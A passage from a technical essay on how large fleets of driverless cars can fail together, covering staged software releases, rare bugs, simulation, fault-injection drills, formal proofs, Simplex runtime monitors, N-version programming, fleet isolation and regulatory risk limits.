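| Once in 10,000 days | Almost 100% | 1,000 |
| Once in 47,000 days | 95% | 214 |
| Once in 100,000 days | 75% | 100 |
| Once in 1,000,000 days | 13% | 10 |

The random defects that get through are mostly rare, so the company would usually have time to fix them after a few incidents. This assumes that it notices even a single failure. If the cars don't record the problem and owners report only one case in ten, the trial needs ten times as many cars for the same result.

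Tesla could have used a much smaller first group in 2021. It received 39 reports in about two days, or roughly one per 600 vehicle-days. At that rate, a group of 1,800 cars would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one report in a single day. The corrected software reached all but 17 of the affected cars by October 29, four days after Tesla began sending it out.

A defect triggered by a date after the trial ends would go undetected, however many cars took part. If the trigger date comes once a year, a 14-day trial held at a random time has about a 4% chance of including it.

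The trial can also miss an overload. Suppose the update adds a feature that needs a new server, which can handle 100,000 cars. With 10,000 cars, the server runs at a tenth of its capacity and responds promptly. Engineers who measure the load per car can multiply it by the planned number of cars to predict whether the server will reach its limit. But the load may jump once the server reaches that limit, because cars usually resend requests that get no response. If each car resends its request three times, the load can quadruple. In the worst case, the server keeps processing requests that have already timed out, and recovers only when fewer than 25,000 cars are using it.

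Widening the release in steps limits the damage from an overload that nobody predicted. If the company goes from 10,000 cars to 100,000, then to a million and then to all 10 million, the server reaches its limit when only one car in 100 has the feature. Doubling the number each time is gentler, but with 14 days per step, the last cars would get the update after 140 days. A company that updates its software every few weeks can't release every version this slowly. Urgent repairs have to go out even faster, so they get the least testing, as when Tesla's engineers tested one overnight.

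Interactions between the fleet's cars are even harder to observe, because the first cars released seldom meet. A fleet of 10 million would be about one in 30 American vehicles, while the first 10,000 would be one in 30,000. If the whole fleet were on the road, about 330,000 of its cars would be directly behind another car from the fleet. With only the first 10,000, the average number would be one third, a millionth as many. The company could release the whole first group in one city so that its cars met more often, but it would learn less about other cities' weather and roads.

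### Five-thousand-year bugs

A large fleet in service reveals rare faults that no trial could be expected to find. In the early 1980s, Ed Adams of IBM published a study of nine large software systems over many years of use. According to *Software Metrics Programs*, about 34% of the known faults in each system each caused a failure less than once in 5,000 years on average, and fewer than 2% caused one more often than every five years. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, put the share of "5,000-year bugs" at over 60%, possibly because they also count somewhat more frequent faults. The lower figure agrees with the one Littlewood and Strigini gave in 1993.

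These rare faults hardly matter to someone with one machine. Suppose 20 of a program's faults each cause a failure once every five years, and 340 others each cause one every 5,000 years. The 20 frequent faults together make the machine fail about every three months, while the 340 rare ones together make it fail about once in 15 years.

A large fleet encounters even the rare ones regularly:

| Machines in use | How often one 5,000-year bug appears |
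|---|---|
| 100 trial cars running day and night | Every 50 years |
| 1 million cars driving an hour a day | Every 44 days |
| 10 million cars driving an hour a day | Every 4 days |
| 1 million machines running day and night | Every 44 hours |

If a bug makes one car stop by mistake, the company can learn about it from that car and fix it in all the others. Field records have also supported claims of much lower failure rates than trials before release could. *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) cites an estimate of one failure per 25 million hours for potentially safety-related functions in some control and monitoring systems. Another estimate, which the paper calls tentative, is one per 10 million to 100 million hours for some aircraft software.

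Field data can even limit the risk from faults that nobody has found yet. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, assume that engineers correct each fault as soon as it causes a failure. A fault with failure rate r has a probability of exp(−rt) of remaining hidden for t hours of use. After that time, it therefore adds an average of

r × exp(−rt)

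to the program's failure rate. If r is high, the fault has almost certainly appeared and engineers have removed it. If r is low, the fault adds little. The worst case is r = 1/t, at which the fault adds 1/(e × t), where e is about 2.718. For a program that started with N faults, the expected failure rate is then at most

N / (e × t)

A million cars that each drive an hour a day accumulate 365 million vehicle-hours in a year. If their software started with 1,000 faults, its expected failure rate after that year is at most about one per million vehicle-hours, whatever the rates of the individual faults. If engineers need to see five failures before they can identify a fault, the limit is five times as high. These limits come from a formula by Bishop and Bloomfield, who compared it with data from an experiment on programs with 31 faults. Most times between failures were longer than the minimum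 the formula predicted.

The formula holds only while the mix of conditions is stable, and a new shared trigger changes that mix. Bishop and Bloomfield point out that software entering a new mode of use has effectively no relevant experience. The Honda clocks that failed on January 1, 2022, had run for years in many cars, but that use had never included that date.

Software also fails consistently, unlike worn brake pads. As Littlewood and Strigini explain, a program that fails on a particular input, in a particular state and with particular timing, will always fail under those conditions until someone removes the fault. Every other copy that meets those conditions will fail too.

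The formula's t must be calendar time when a cause affects every car at once. After one year, the upper bound for each hidden fault of this kind is one stoppage of the whole fleet every 2.7 years.

### What scenario tests measure

Most driving is uneventful, so engineers would waste a lot of time waiting for dangerous situations on the road. In scenario-based testing, they choose the situations themselves, such as a car cutting in at close range, and vary the speeds, distances and weather. They run most of these tests in simulation and some on a track.

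The 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues argues that this approach lacks a statistical foundation. There are too many combinations to test them all, and no agreed rule for when to stop. Engineers who have covered every situation on their list still don't know how likely the car is to fail in ordinary use. For that they also need to know how often each type of situation occurs:

overall failure probability = sum over all types of (share of situations × failure probability in that type)

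Suppose a car fails once in a million ordinary situations and once in 1,000 construction zones. If construction zones are 0.1% of the situations it encounters, it fails about twice in a million situations overall. If they are 1%, it fails about 11 times in a million, more than five times as often, even though the test results are the same.

These shares can also change for many cars in a fleet at once. Dark traffic lights are normally a tiny share of the intersections that Waymo's cars cross, but during the December 2025 blackout, cars in a large part of San Francisco came to one dark light after another. Even an accurate yearly average would not show this change.

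Zhao and colleagues also show that chosen scenarios are not always better than random driving for finding defects. In the following example, a defect affects only one of 100 types of situation, and engineers can run 10,000 tests. They either sample situations at random, as ordinary driving does, or test each type 100 times.

| | The type is 0.01% of driving, and the car fails in 5% of cases | The type is 50% of driving, and the car fails in 0.1% of cases |
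|---|---|---|
| Chance that random tests miss the defect | 95% | 0.7% |
| Chance that equally divided tests miss it | 0.6% | 90% |

Triggers for joint failures, such as blackouts and clock changes, are usually rare in ordinary driving, so choosing scenarios is the better way to look for them. But the 0.6% figure holds only if the dangerous type is one of the 100. If nobody has listed it, the divided tests will certainly miss it.

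The simulator may also not match the road. Zhao and colleagues propose checking this by comparing failure rates in the two. In their hypothetical example, cars have near misses in 17 of 500 situations on the road (3.4%) and in 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The engineers want to be 95% confident that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other, but these results give them only 83% confidence. They improve the simulator until it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 situations (2.9%), which is close enough to the road rate, and then use it to simulate another 50,000 situations.

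The comparison works much less well for rare failures, as the paper acknowledges. A small sample of real trips will usually contain none, and a simulator that leaves out their cause won't produce any either. For example, a simulator that doesn't model the mobile network could agree perfectly with 500 real trips if the network worked throughout them.

### Simulating many copies of the same driver

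Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that engineers need to simulate only the car under test and a few others. A car reacts to what it can see, and traffic rules make it responsible for a limited stretch of road. If every car drives safely within its own stretch, the whole system is safe, however many cars there are.

Researchers reduced traffic to three situations, in which a car follows a road, merges into another or crosses one. For each, they calculated the most difficult positions and speeds from which a car could still proceed safely. A car that passes those tests should also pass easier ones. Four open-source driving programs, including Baidu's Apollo, did badly, with failures including accidents, software faults and traffic violations that random simulation would have been unlikely to produce.

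This is a good argument about collisions, provided every car passes. It does not rule out traffic waves, because cars can keep a safe distance and still amplify one another's braking. It also leaves out things a car depends on but cannot see on the road, such as a server or the date.

Tests with scripted traffic can also miss collisions. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an automated car avoids another vehicle that follows a fixed script. When the same driving software controls both vehicles, with their starting positions and destinations unchanged, each reacts to the other and they collide.

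The researchers wrote a search program called EVITA to find such cases. It starts with ten random traffic scenes, then repeatedly changes and recombines the cars' positions, speeds and destinations and the timing of the traffic lights. In each round it favors scenes in which cars often change their plans because of other cars, lights or signs. It also favors variety and small numbers of cars, since engineers can more easily work out what went wrong in a scene with three cars than in one with eight.

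Cavaleri and colleagues used EVITA to test two driving programs in simulation. They ran Apollo with two to five cars on a city block in Sunnyvale, California, and a research program called FrenetiX with two to eight cars on highways and suburban roads. In the Apollo tests, EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 kinds, which differed in speed, angle or point of impact. DoppelTest, an older search program, found 30 collisions of four kinds. EVITA also found more cases of speeding and of cars ignoring traffic lights and stop signs.

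The collision counts don't show how often such crashes would happen on the road, because EVITA searches for scenarios that cause them. The researchers also used a version of Apollo from an earlier study, which may differ considerably from the software Baidu's taxis run now. But the results show that some interaction failures need only a handful of cars. Others need more cars and more time, and the FrenetiX simulations lasted at most 20 seconds, too short for a long traffic jam to develop.

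Computing power is probably not the main obstacle to larger simulations. EVITA took 76 to 92 seconds to generate and run each Apollo scene on a computer with 16 processor cores. If the time grows in proportion to the number of cars, simulating 1,000 copies of Apollo for an hour would take roughly a month on that computer, or less than an hour on 1,000 such computers, which a large company can afford.

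In *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, Dawson and Fan (2023) searched for joint failures in small simulated systems: up to ten drones flying in formation, up to 32 robots playing hide-and-seek, and a power grid with up to 57 nodes and 80 lines. Their program looked for plausible conditions that caused severe failures, such as winds that made drones lose contact with one another, and then adjusted the design to prevent those failures. The researchers had to specify in advance what could vary and how likely each value was.

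That requirement applies to every simulator, since it contains only the dependencies its authors put in. Suppose engineers had simulated the San Francisco blackout in advance, with all 829 Waymo cars and every dark traffic light. If the simulated remote staff had answered every request at once, the cars would have crossed the city with little trouble. To reproduce the backlog, the engineers would have had to think of including a limited number of workers and a realistic time for each answer, though adding these takes only a few lines of code.

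Engineers can make such omissions less likely by recording every server, map, clock and person that a car relies on during a few weeks of service. The record would include the remote staff and both mobile networks, but not the fact that one substation powers masts on both, because that information belongs to other companies.

### Cutting off services on purpose

Engineers can also disrupt the real system under controlled conditions, a method called fault injection. They disconnect a service, slow it down or flood it with requests, and watch how the machines and the staff respond. Internet companies have used this method for years. Netflix, for example, wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down some of the company's servers at random during working hours.

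A drill has an advantage over scenario tests and simulation because engineers have to guess only which service might fail, not why. Cars that lose their connection face much the same situation whether the cause is a fire, a programming error or an unpaid bill.

A taxi company could disconnect 150 empty cars early in the morning. If 2% of its cars would stop in a traffic lane when they lose the network, the drill would have a 95% chance of including at least one of these cars. The result would apply only to the current software, so the company would have to repeat the drill after major updates.

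A company can add simulated requests to its remote staff's queue to overload them without stopping any cars. Suppose ten workers can together answer ten requests a minute and normally receive five. If the company adds 15 simulated requests a minute, the queue grows by ten a minute. After ten minutes, 100 requests are in the queue, and a new one would wait ten minutes for a worker. The company can move real requests to the front of the queue so that no passenger has to wait.

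The evidence that driverless fleets hold such drills is indirect. Waymo's cars had handled smaller outages before the San Francisco blackout, but those were real events, not drills. Koopman suggested mock disaster drills, but that does not show whether Waymo already held some. A realistic exercise with police and firefighters might have revealed the reported problem with the cars' manual overrides before July 4, 2026.

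A small drill that disconnects 150 cars does not show what happens when 4,000 reconnect at the same moment and all request new maps. Simulated requests can show how long the queue gets, but not how much longer each answer takes when the real cars are stuck in a jam. A drill with the whole fleet could measure both, but it might block the city's streets.

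## Proof, and designs that limit how many machines fail together

Trials, simulations and drills cover a limited number of cases, but a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many, including every possible number of cars on a road. In formal verification, engineers write a precise model of a system and prove that it has a stated property in every case the model covers. Companies can also limit the damage from unforeseen failures by building the fleet so that one failure cannot easily reach every machine.

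### From two cars to any number

In 2011, Loos, Platzer and Nistor, in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, proved that cars using a certain kind of cruise control never collide, however many of them share a highway. They began with two cars in one lane. The leader may speed up or brake as it likes. No car can brake harder than B or accelerate harder than A, every car can brake at a rate of at least b, and no car takes longer than ε seconds to notice a change and respond. The follower, driving at speed v, is safely behind a leader driving at speed w if

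follower's position + v²/(2b) < leader's position + w²/(2B)

This means the follower would stop behind the leader if both started braking now, even if the leader had the best brakes and the follower the worst.

The follower may brake at any time. It may accelerate or hold its speed only if the condition would still hold after ε seconds in the worst case, in which it speeds up as hard as it can while the leader brakes. That requires an extra margin of

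(A/b + 1) × (A × ε²/2 + ε × v)

Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s, with b = 6 m/s², B = 8 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and a delay of half a second. The condition requires a gap of 19 m and the margin adds 20 m, so the follower has to brake if the gap is less than about 39 m. If the condition holds at the start, and every permitted action preserves it until the next decision, it always holds. Such a condition is called an invariant.

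The next step was to extend the proof to a lane with any number of cars. Each car watches only the car directly ahead. If the first car would stop behind the second, and the second behind the third, then the first would also stop behind the third. The same reasoning applies along the whole lane. Only the two-car part of the proof deals with brakes and delays, so a manufacturer with a different cruise control would have to redo only that part.

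Loos and colleagues then let cars appear in the lane and disappear from it at any moment, to represent merging. When a car leaves, the gap only gets larger. A car may enter only if it will be safely behind the car ahead and the car behind will be safely behind it. For a highway with several lanes, they treated a car that is changing lanes as being in both until it has left the first. This also handles the case where two cars change lanes at once and the car between them is asked both to slow down and to speed up. Under the proven rules, neither of the two cars changing lanes may move over until the gaps are large enough.

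No finite test could establish this, because a test with 1,000 cars leaves out the case of 1,001. But the proof rests on several assumptions:

- The road is straight.
- Every car on it follows the rules.
- Every car learns the exact position and speed of the car ahead within ε seconds.
- Brakes and engines respond to commands at once and stay within the limits A, b and B.

Loos and colleagues left curved lanes, inaccurate sensors and unsynchronized clocks for future work. Platzer cautioned in *New methods keep bugs out of software for self-driving cars* (2011) that any real system would be more complicated than the model. Researchers have since relaxed some of the assumptions. *Safety Certified Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control under Unreliable Inter-vehicle Communications* (2016) applies the same kind of proof to cars whose radio messages may not arrive. In *Efficiency Analysis of Formally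 Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers* (2013), Loos, Witmer and colleagues studied how long a car should wait for such a message. A longer wait makes the message more likely to arrive, but the car may then accelerate less.

If every car on the road obeyed these rules, a false stop across the whole fleet would cause no collisions. But the rules always permit braking, so the proof does not rule out the stop itself, even if a million cars brake in the same second and never move again. It does not rule out traffic waves either.

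Engineers would have to prove a second property to rule out needless stops. In *Verifying Cyber-Physical Interactions in Safety-Critical Systems*, Mitra, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2013) distinguish safety, meaning a system never enters a forbidden state, from progress, meaning it reaches its goal within a certain time. A car can always satisfy safety by standing still, unless a blocked road counts as a forbidden state. Progress is harder to guarantee because it also depends on everything the car needs to continue, such as a working map server or an answer from remote staff.

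### What Alice's test miles missed

Mitra and colleagues use an example of a design failure from their own experience. Alice was a Ford van that a Caltech-led team of 50 students and researchers converted into a driverless car for the 2007 Urban Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the American military research agency. Its software consisted of 48 programs. During the third round, Alice tried to turn left into traffic, strayed from its planned path and began to stutter in the middle of a busy intersection, which put it out of the competition.

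The path planner had plotted a sharp turn at low speed. To protect the steering system, other software limited how quickly the steering could move at low speed, so Alice could not follow the path. A collision-prevention program detected the deviation and braked. The planner then plotted a new path from the van's new position, with an even sharper turn, and the cycle repeated.

Each program did what its designers intended, but the team had tested each one separately, with informal assumptions about what the others would do. The combination that caused the failure did not appear in more than 300 miles of autonomous test driving or in hours of simulation. By the rule of three, 300 miles without the failure only rule out a rate higher than about one in 100 miles, and those miles probably included few slow, sharp turns into traffic. If Alice had been a fleet of 10,000 vans, all of them could have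 got stuck at the same kind of intersection.

Afterwards, the researchers modeled the van, Alice, and its controller, but left open what the planner and the brakes would do. They could prove that the van would stay close to its path only if the brakes did not engage too often, the turns were not too sharp for the length of the path, and the controller updated its commands quickly enough for the van's speed. At the intersection, Alice apparently broke the first two conditions. An engineer who had known the conditions beforehand could have checked whether the planner and the collision program met them.

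The researchers had the advantage of hindsight, and they had to find a suitable invariant themselves, which takes insight. In 2013, fully automatic analysis was becoming feasible only for systems with simple, linear dynamics and about a dozen continuously changing quantities.

Proofs have also revealed mistakes before an accident. In *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems*, an interview by MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, Platzer describes a model of the European train control system whose designers had used a few simulations to choose the point where a train starts to brake. Raising the speed slightly caused a collision in the model. A colleague used Platzer's proof software on a robot for skull surgery and found two subtle flaws that the robot's developers had missed despite careful checks. For cars, *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential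 Dynamic Logic* (2022) compares several versions of the program that decides when to brake or accelerate. The proofs showed that small changes to the program's logic created dangerous special cases.

### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Nobody can currently verify the large neural networks in a modern driving system this way, because the methods do not scale to networks of that size and engineers cannot state precisely what counts as correct for tasks like recognizing a pedestrian. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, proposed the Simplex architecture as a way around this. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them.

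*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list without adding, deleting or changing any item, and then check whether the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

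Checking whether a steering command is right is harder, so a Simplex monitor checks whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. Sha's real example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747, which airlines had used for over 25 years. The sophisticated controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle. In MIRI's *Kathleen Fisher on High-Assurance Systems*, Fisher, who managed a DARPA program on verified vehicles and other machines, explains that engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the basic controller, but not the intelligent system. She considered verifying those three parts within reach of existing methods.

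Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, built on a version of this design for driverless cars. A simple program looks for obstacles in the measurements of a lidar, a sensor that scans with laser light. Within the limits of its model, it is certain to detect any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least

k × x + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program (this b is a height, not a braking rate). In an invented example with k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 m, the program detects a 70 cm obstacle from 50 m away. A car that responds within half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop in that distance from up to about 78 km/h. At or below that speed, it avoids such an obstacle even if the neural network misses it completely. The guarantee assumes that the lidar works and that obstacles are stationary or moving away.

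In the earlier version, the monitor could respond only with a full stop, and it often braked for obstacles in other lanes. So Bansal and colleagues let it first request a new plan from the neural network, and use the network's lane markings to ignore obstacles beside the road. They prove that the monitor may use information from software unconnected with obstacle detection, but not from software that obstacle detection relies on, because one fault could then cause errors in both. In their main test, the lane markings and the obstacle detection came from the same driving model and the same sensors, so the two may be less independent in practice than in the proof.

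*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) gives the monitor more choices by letting a mobile robot switch between several verified controllers depending on the situation. The robot stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

In a fleet, the monitor is one more piece of shared software. The proof for the lidar program guarantees that it won't miss certain obstacles, but doesn't rule out false ones. If the first snowfall of the winter produced false obstacles on every street, every car in the city could stop even though each monitor worked as designed. Simplex protects against many different errors in the complex controller by responding to all of them the same way, usually with a stop. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most such monitors focus on the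 individual vehicle, for example on collisions and the edges of the road. A fleet would also need to track how many cars have stopped at once, and where.

### A wrong assumption in every car

Platzer concedes that mistakes in a model could give engineers "a true, undeniable proof, which just does not apply to reality". This is an ordinary engineering risk for a single car, but every car in a fleet relies on the same proof, so they all share the same mistake.

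Suppose engineers assumed that every car can brake at 6 m/s² or more, but a faulty brake update limits the whole fleet to 5 m/s². The cars still keep the 39 m gap that was proven safe at 30 m/s, but with weaker brakes they need 55 m. Nothing looks wrong until a car from another manufacturer brakes at 8 m/s² in front of one of them, and the car behind hits it at about 10 m/s.

Trying to prove that a robot is safe can reveal such assumptions. Platzer's group proved that a robot avoids stationary obstacles, and then that it avoids obstacles that can move anywhere. The second proof failed until they added a limit on how fast an obstacle can move. The verified robot kept away from narrow doorways, which frustrated the researchers until they realized that something might come around the corner. A controller that other engineers had built without a proof treated walls as fixed and collided with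 obstacles emerging from behind them. But the proof could reveal this danger only because the model included moving obstacles. A proof cannot reveal that a robot depends on a calendar or a map server if the model leaves them out.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that mathematical proof is the only reliable way to keep much more powerful AI under control. They said AI could discover proofs that are too difficult for people, and a short, trusted program could check them. Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can measure or model the physical world in enough detail to give strong guarantees about it.

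The disagreement about proof is mainly over the model of the system, because a computer can reliably check a finished proof, whoever wrote it. AI has made proofs easier to find, but proving the wrong statement doesn't help. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise in which large AI models would draft requirements, look for missing assumptions and suggest test cases, and separate tools would check their output wherever engineers can define correctness. Engineers would concentrate proofs on the simpler parts of a system and the connections between them, and use a Simplex monitor while the machine runs.

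This is a research agenda, and it lists writing good requirements among the unsolved problems. The approach could also create a new common cause of failure, because manufacturers that used the same AI model to draft their requirements might all leave out the same hazard.

### Separately written programs fail on the same inputs

A fleet that runs two different driving programs should be safer from a single defect than a fleet that runs one. How much safer depends on whether the programs have different weaknesses.

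The classic test of independence is the 27-program experiment that Littlewood and Strigini cited as evidence against it. Knight and Leveson describe the experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all of them ran on the same million inputs.

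Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if they failed independently, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. They failed together 325 times, compared with about twice if their failures had been independent.

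Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' mathematics. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when a computer rounds its numbers. The experiment covered only one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience, so the factor of ten may not apply elsewhere. Knight and Leveson concluded only that separate versions can be less reliable than the usual calculation predicts, not that they are useless.

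Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already put into mathematical form the explanation that Littlewood and Strigini later gave, that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs people might write for a task that would fail on input x. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this is

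P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, a tenth of all programs fail on each of them, and no program fails on the rest. A program then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million, but they both fail on one in 10,000.

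Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many versions of a program a system would need if the versions decide by majority vote. In one of their examples, each version fails twice in 10,000 runs. Getting the system below one failure in a billion runs would take five versions if they failed independently, but it takes 17 if some inputs are harder than others to a plausible degree. If more than half of all possible versions would fail on an input, adding versions makes the vote on that input more likely to be wrong.

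AI has since made it easy to write many versions. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents from five AI vendors, which wrote 69 programs from the original specification in three programming languages. The programs that passed the acceptance test failed less often than the students' programs, but they still failed together.

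| Programs | Inputs on which two or more should fail if independent | Inputs on which two or more did fail |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The totals in the last column are nearly identical, so the same few hundred inputs were probably hard in all three languages. Switching AI vendors or languages evidently did not remove the shared mistakes. The experiment did not involve cars, but driving programs trained on similar data could well have similar gaps.

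Running a different program on each half of a fleet would still help if only one program had the defect. It would not help against a mistake in a rule both programs share, such as the 57 Hz shutdown that several inverter manufacturers took from the same standard. Two programs also cost far more to develop than one, and each gets only half the experience on the road. In Bishop and Bloomfield's formula, halving the hours of use doubles the upper limit on the failure rate from undiscovered faults. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* summarizes an earlier paper in which Sha warned that splitting a development budget between versions can lower reliability as well as raise it, and that a simple, reliable core matters more than the degree of diversity.

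### Ten groups instead of one

A company can also run the same program on every machine but give groups of machines separate supporting systems. It could divide a million cars into ten groups of 100,000, each with its own update server, cloud servers, map release and digital keys for authorizing commands. A failed server or a stolen key would then affect only one group.

Suppose a million cars share one system, and such failures stop all of them once every 100 years on average. If the cars are split into ten isolated groups of 100,000, each group still fails once a century on average, so one of them fails about every ten years. Failures are then ten times as frequent and a tenth the size, but the average is still 10,000 stopped cars a year, and each car's failure rate is the same.

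Real groups usually share some causes of failure. In the last two rows of the table, 5% of each group's failures come from causes that affect all ten groups, such as a defect in the driving software.

| Design | Cars stopped at once | How often | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 1,000,000 | Every 100 years | 10,000 |
| Ten groups, nothing shared | 100,000 | Every 10 years | 10,000 |
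| Ten groups, 5% shared: one group stops | 100,000 | Every 10.5 years | 9,500 |
| Ten groups, 5% shared: all groups stop | 1,000,000 | Every 2,000 years | 500 |

In this example, even imperfect isolation makes a total stop 20 times rarer. If the number of recovery crews is fixed, the total time that stopped cars block the road grows roughly with the square of the number of stopped cars, so fully isolated groups also cut the average blocked time per year to about a tenth. The company learns faster too, since ten groups provide ten group-years of experience in each calendar year.

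If each group is one city's fleet, a failure stops every car in that city. Each city loses only a tenth of its cars if the company mixes the groups across cities, and far fewer streets close. But mixing makes false braking more dangerous, because only some of the cars on a road brake.

Separate update groups go further than a staged release, which ends with every car on the same version. The company could permanently keep some groups one version behind, so that a defect introduced by the newest version would never be in the whole fleet at once. This arrangement would not stop an old defect triggered by a date, because both versions would contain it.

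The biggest drawback of staggered updates is that safety fixes arrive later. Suppose a known defect causes one incident per 10,000 vehicle-days, or 100 a day in a fleet of a million cars. If the company sends the fix to one of ten equal groups each day, the last group waits nine days. The fleet accumulates 4.5 million vehicle-days without the fix, leading to about 450 incidents that an immediate release would have prevented. The company could let emergency fixes skip the schedule, but it would then need a channel that reaches every car at once, and it would use that channel for its least tested updates.

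Separate staff are also less efficient. In the earlier example of 50 cars that each request help after ten minutes of driving, a car waits 0.1 seconds on average if ten workers share one queue. If each worker serves only five of the cars, the average wait rises to about 28 seconds, because one worker may be busy while another has nothing to do. A company could keep a common queue on ordinary days and split it only when requests surge, if the switch works during a surge.

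### Fallbacks, random delays and limits on commands

Isolation reduces the number of machines that lose a service, and a local fallback lets those machines keep some of their functions without it. A car can store the maps for its area and enough instructions to finish its trip or find a parking space without a connection. A thermostat can keep following its last schedule. A warehouse robot can drive to the end of the cells already reserved for it and then stop, which avoids collisions but doesn't keep orders moving.

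Engineers have to decide what a car should do if nobody answers its request for help. If cars wait indefinitely at dark traffic lights, the whole fleet can stop when the staff are overloaded. If they proceed after 30 seconds, they skip a check their designers considered necessary. Pulling over is usually a reasonable compromise, as long as the cars don't all choose the same place.

Fallback software also rarely runs. If the network is down 0.01% of the time, a million cars that each drive an hour a day accumulate 365 million vehicle-hours a year, but only about 36,500 of them without a connection. Many of those hours come from the same few outages, so they provide even less independent experience. A company that never cuts the connection on purpose will know its fallback software far less well than its ordinary software.

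Random delays help when many machines would otherwise act at the same instant, as with heat pumps that all start at 6 a.m. If 4,000 cars reconnect after an outage and each waits a random time of up to ten minutes before requesting a new map, the server gets about seven requests a second instead of 4,000 at once. Engineers can't delay emergency braking this way, since the car may be braking for a child, but they can remove some shared triggers. For example, software that only needs to measure intervals can use the time since the car started, which differs from car to car, instead of the calendar date.

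Commands from the company need limits too. Suppose a company has 10 million cars, and its servers can send a command that changes how they drive to at most 1% of them per minute, unless two people approve a faster rate. If staff notice a mistaken stop command after five minutes, it has reached 500,000 cars, about 21,000 of them moving. Each car could also check whether a command makes sense where it is, and pull over if told to stop in a fast lane. The cars or a separate system must enforce the rate limit, because an intruder who controls the command server could switch off a limit enforced there.

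The same limit would also slow useful commands, since reaching every car at 1% per minute takes 100 minutes. Tesla's engineers needed to switch off automatic braking quickly in 2021, and Waymo restricted its whole fleet on the day one of its cars drove into floodwater. A company could let restrictions that make cars more cautious spread faster than other changes, but it would have to keep the limit on stop commands.

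## Approving a whole fleet: safety cases, standards and regulators

Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to divide a fleet into groups, limit stop commands or rehearse a blackout. A regulator could require these measures, but it would have to approve the fleet as well as the car. Approval of a car model usually stays valid whether the manufacturer sells 100 cars or a million. A fleet approval would have to state how many cars it covers, in which cities, with how many remote staff and which shared servers, because the risk of a joint failure depends on all of these. The company would need a new approval to grow, even if the cars had not changed.

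### Ten deaths a year, or 1,000 once a century

Suppose two fleets drive the same number of miles and each causes ten deaths a year on average, so their death rates per mile are the same. One has ten accidents a year that each kill one person. The other goes decades without a death, but about once a century a single failure kills 1,000 people.

Engineers who assess dams and chemical plants distinguish such cases with a frequency-number curve, which plots F(N), the number of accidents per year that kill at least N people, against N. Adding up F(N) for N = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives the average number of deaths a year, which is ten for both fleets. But the first fleet's curve starts at ten accidents a year and drops to zero at N = 2, while the second fleet's curve stays at 0.01 up to N = 1,000.

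Regulators can then set a limit on F(N) that becomes stricter as N grows. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator of workplace safety, gives one point on such a line in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the chance is above one in 5,000 a year. The second fleet exceeds this limit 50-fold. To cover other numbers of deaths, analysts extend the point to a line:

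F(N) ≤ C / N^a

The exponent a determines how steeply the limit falls, and C follows from HSE's point.

| | a = 1 (C = 0.01) | a = 2 (C = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for one or more deaths | Once in 100 years | Once in 2 years |
| Limit for 1,000 or more deaths | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 2 million years |
| First fleet exceeds its limit | 1,000-fold | 20-fold |
| Second fleet exceeds its limit | 1,000-fold | 20,000-fold |

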